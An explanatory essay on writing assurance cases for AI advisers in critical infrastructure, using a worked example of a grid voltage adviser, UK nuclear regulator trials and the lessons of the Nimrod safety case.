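A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. *Safety cases*, guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the example that reactor fuel will keep its radioactive products contained in normal operation and foreseeable faults. Evidence can include calculations, test results, operating records and measurements of human performance. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. ONR also expects a case to set out its assumptions and weaknesses.

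Suppose a utility claims that its operators will hear the voltage alarm. Its evidence is a test in which they heard it. The argument is that the test used the same speaker in the same room, and the assumption is that nobody has turned the volume down since. The doubt is whether they would hear it over other alarms, since none were sounding during the test.

A compliance checklist shows only that a company has done what a rule requires. It can record that operators were trained even if they are still too slow to respond. A model evaluation measures how a model performs on a set of tests, but not whether anyone can act on its output in time. Both can serve as evidence in an assurance case, but they cannot replace the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares this with aviation, where aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout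 their development, not just because they do not crash in tests.

### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025), from the University of York, proposes a way to join the technical and social parts of a case through an argument that is balanced, integrated and grounded.

A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as fairness, privacy and human autonomy, and gives the people affected or their representatives a say. For example, a plan that protected a power grid by always disconnecting the same district might be safe but unfair.

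In an integrated argument, claims about one part of the problem refine claims about another. Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Clinicians identify the risk that it will recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose pressure is already high. Engineers then penalise the model for such recommendations in training. A reviewer can trace the training objective back to the patient risk.

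A grounded assurance argument connects evidence about AI to established safety practice. For example, an accuracy of 99 percent says little about safety until someone works out which hazards errors in the other 1 percent of cases could cause.

The BIG argument has four connected parts. For the AI voltage adviser, an ethics argument would justify which risks are acceptable, and to whom. A system safety argument would identify the hazards and the controls on them, including backups, monitoring and human oversight. It would also set requirements for the model, such as giving advice before voltage passes 424 kilovolts. A third argument would show that the model meets those requirements and that its training and test data suit the task. The fourth covers general-purpose models, and the company would need it only if the adviser used one, perhaps a language model to explain its advice.

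Staffing and decision rights fit into the system safety argument as conditions for human oversight, but they have no separate part in the assurance case, and a hurried author could reduce them to "a trained operator is present". A utility would do better to give governance and human factors their own claims, with named owners.

### Trial cases in the nuclear industry

Nuclear regulators have begun to try assurance cases for AI. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project in which regulators, nuclear companies and AI experts drafted mock cases for two uses of machine learning, inspecting welds and characterising radioactive waste. Each mock case had three main claims: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them.

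For the welds, the target was to detect at least 90 percent of serious defects, with 95 percent confidence. A model that found all 29 defects in a test would just meet it, because a model that detects only 90 percent would find all 29 less than 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). But well-made welds have few defects, so even 29 good examples may be hard to find. Engineers could use artificial examples or images from other applications, but they would then have to explain in the assurance argument why these resemble the real defects closely enough.

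In one waste project, AI would pick out particular items for sorting, which operators now do by hand. The current process sends no items to the wrong place, while the AI detects about 80 percent of its target items. A separate radiation detector, without AI, checks the items the AI identifies. This should catch wrong selections, but a check limited to those items could not catch items the AI missed. The assurance case would therefore also need a claim about what happens to missed items, which evaluating the model alone would not provide.

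ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing regulation, although it had limited information and did not take a formal regulatory position. Participants in an international project that produced a mock case for AI monitoring of nuclear plants concluded that explainability alone was not enough for uses with serious safety consequences, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). They suggested checking the AI system's output against fixed rules or a physics model.

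### A worked case for the voltage adviser

The hazard analysis of the voltage adviser has already supplied most of the numbers for its assurance case. The operator has to connect a reactor before voltage reaches 435 kilovolts. The top claim could be:

*With version 7 of the adviser in use, one qualified operator on duty and no other fault in progress, the control room can keep every substation below 435 kilovolts when voltage rises by up to 1.5 kilovolts a minute.*

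This claim is narrower than "the adviser is safe", so people can test it. The table gives one supporting claim for each strand and a fourth that depends on all three.

| Subject | Claim | Evidence | Owner | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical architecture | The adviser recommends the reactor by 424 kilovolts, and a separate alarm sounds at 420 | Replays of 300 past voltage rises; alarm tests with the adviser off | Chief control engineer | Protection engineer from outside the project |
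| Human factors | Every operator who may work alone can connect a reactor within six minutes | Slowest times from night drills, with and without the adviser | Training manager | Safety officer who times shifts unannounced |
| Governance | Only tested versions run, only qualified operators work alone, and they may withdraw the adviser without permission | Version log, rosters, vendor contract, records of withdrawals | Operations director | Internal auditor who reports to the board |
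| All three | An operator who waits for the adviser's recommendation still has time to connect the reactor | The timing calculation below, plus full rehearsals | Control-room manager | Safety team with the power to suspend the adviser |

Let a be the voltage at which the advice arrives, r the rate of rise and t the time the operator needs. The time to spare is

(435 − a) ÷ r − t = (435 − 424) ÷ 1.5 − 6 = 1 minute 20 seconds

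This fourth claim needs evidence for every strand. Without the replays, nobody knows whether the advice will arrive at 424 kilovolts, and without the drills, the six-minute figure is a guess. The company also needs the version log and the rosters, because otherwise it cannot tell whether the replays and drills tested the current model and crew.

The control-room manager owns the fourth claim but does not need authority over the engineers, the trainers or the budget. The manager has to check that the three sets of evidence still fit together, and tell the safety team if they do not. The company remains legally responsible for the whole case.

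The owners should also agree in advance which events reopen it. In the table, each event happens separately.

| Event | New figure | Time to spare | Who reopens the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | Advice arrives at 427 kilovolts | 40 seconds too little | Chief control engineer |
| Staff cuts | The operator also covers another desk and needs 8 minutes | 40 seconds too little | Operations director |
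| Failed drill | The slowest operator takes 7.5 minutes | 10 seconds too little | Training manager |
| New operating range | A power station closes, and voltage can rise by 2 kilovolts a minute | 30 seconds too little | Chief control engineer |

Until the owners resolve the problem, the company could order operators to act on the 420-kilovolt alarm without waiting for advice. If operators follow the order, they would have at least a minute and a half to spare after any one of the four events. The company could test whether they follow it by running drills in which the alarm sounds but the adviser gives no advice.

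Even with the alarm, an operator who is already dealing with a line fault and needs ten minutes has no time to spare. The top claim excludes this situation, but it can happen on a real grid. To use the adviser when line faults are likely, the company must therefore either put a second operator on duty at those times or first install automatic reactor switching.

### How the Nimrod case went wrong

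In September 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an ageing surveillance aircraft, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which the official Nimrod Review, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called a "lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's findings that the case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers.

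The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Leveson has objected to safety cases partly for this reason, since the people who write them set out to argue that a system is safe.

The Nimrod case also appeared to have been independently checked. According to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems had left many hazards marked "Open" or "Unclassified", often with only vague recommendations for further work. The review found that BAE deliberately did not disclose the scale of this at meetings in 2004. The defence ministry's project team and its outside adviser, QinetiQ, gained a false sense of security.

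In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the result as "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He listed faults that a utility could easily repeat, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and too little input from operators. Fixing a bad case can also be expensive. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case at more than £3 million.

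### Remedies, and the evidence for them

One remedy for confirmation bias is to make doubts part of the case. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard way to record and manage defeaters. For the voltage adviser, a card might record the concern that operators will keep waiting for advice after the alarm sounds. It could also name who raised the concern, the drill that would settle it and a deadline.

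The hazards left "Open" in the Nimrod safety case show that recording a doubt is not enough. If a doubt is still unresolved at its deadline, something should happen automatically, such as narrowing the top claim or suspending the adviser. Otherwise a busy manager can leave it open for years.

The Nimrod Review also wanted shorter cases, written by people who know the equipment, and proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" to focus attention on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases. Efforts to simplify safety cases have continued. In June 2026, ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced a single guide to replace two older ones, to make cases practical documents that operators use. The reset is also meant to help Britain build reactors faster and more cheaply, so inspectors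 should check that companies remove duplication and not inconvenient doubts.

AI could make paper safety worse, because a language model can draft hundreds of plausible pages in an afternoon. In its guidance, ONR now expects companies to disclose where they have used AI in preparing a case and to check the material properly. A utility might sensibly use a model to search the case for contradictions and still have people time the drills.

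Assurance cases also go out of date. ONR normally expects a full review at least every ten years, with changes managed in between. A vendor that updates its model monthly would release about 120 versions in that time. If a full case took 60 working days to prepare, rewriting it for every update would take 720 days a year, the work of more than three full-time staff. ONR accepts that not every change requires complete revalidation, and recommends assessing how much each change matters. If a replay test took one day per update, and three updates a year changed the timing enough to need new drills at five days each, the annual work would be 27 days.

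Some checks need almost no work. The control-room software could block any adviser version that the case does not cover, and the rostering system could warn a manager who schedules an unqualified operator to work alone.

The evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is weak. Habli and colleagues, who promote them, acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible rather than because of conclusive evidence. Wilkinson, in a reply to Leveson's criticism, points out that major accidents are rare and have many other influences, so any benefit is hard to isolate. Wilkinson also thinks that critics give the Nimrod safety case too much weight. That is fair, since one terrible case cannot show how most perform, but the same lack of data means supporters cannot show that most of them work. The better reason to write a safety case for the voltage adviser is that it puts the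 adviser's timing and the operator's response in the same calculation, where an error of 40 seconds is easy to see.

### What a small utility could do

A town utility with a dozen staff cannot appoint four owners and four challengers. It could still write a case of two or three pages, with one person owning several claims, as long as someone else challenges them. Two neighbouring utilities could review each other's cases and time each other's drills in a few days a year. Reusable templates, such as those in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), could reduce the writing, although staff would still have to replace every standard assumption with a local fact.

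The utility can also simplify its case by giving the AI less to do. If the AI only suggests a pumping schedule, and an independent float switch prevents the tank from overflowing, the overflow claim rests mainly on the switch. The case would still need a claim about keeping enough water in the tank.

The vendor has to supply some of the evidence: test results for each version, known limitations, advance notice of changes and a way to return to the previous version. ONR warns that intellectual property may make such evidence harder for buyers to obtain. It also expects the operator to be an "intelligent customer", able to judge what a supplier provides, because the operator remains legally accountable. A small utility may lack both the expertise to judge the evidence and the bargaining power to obtain it.

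The state could help with both by paying for a shared simulator, maintaining a pool of reviewers and requiring vendors to supply the evidence. The infrastructure profile that Sheh and Stanley are planning at NIST is meant to offer practical steps for organisations at any level of AI expertise, but it would not by itself give them staff or money.

Sharing the part of the case that covers the vendor's model would save the most work. Suppose 40 small utilities buy the same adviser, and each case needs 30 days of work on the model and five on local conditions. Working separately, the utilities would spend 1,400 days in total. If one qualified team did the work on the model for all of them, the total would fall to 230. An error in that shared work would affect all 40 utilities, so a second team should check it, and each utility would still have to run its own drills. ONR likewise found that moving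 an AI system to a new use means reassessing its case, because the original training data may not suit the new conditions.

If a utility cannot obtain the vendor's evidence or spare the staff for drills, it cannot support the claim that its operators will act in time. It could still use the model to plan maintenance, where staff can wait until morning to act on a recommendation.
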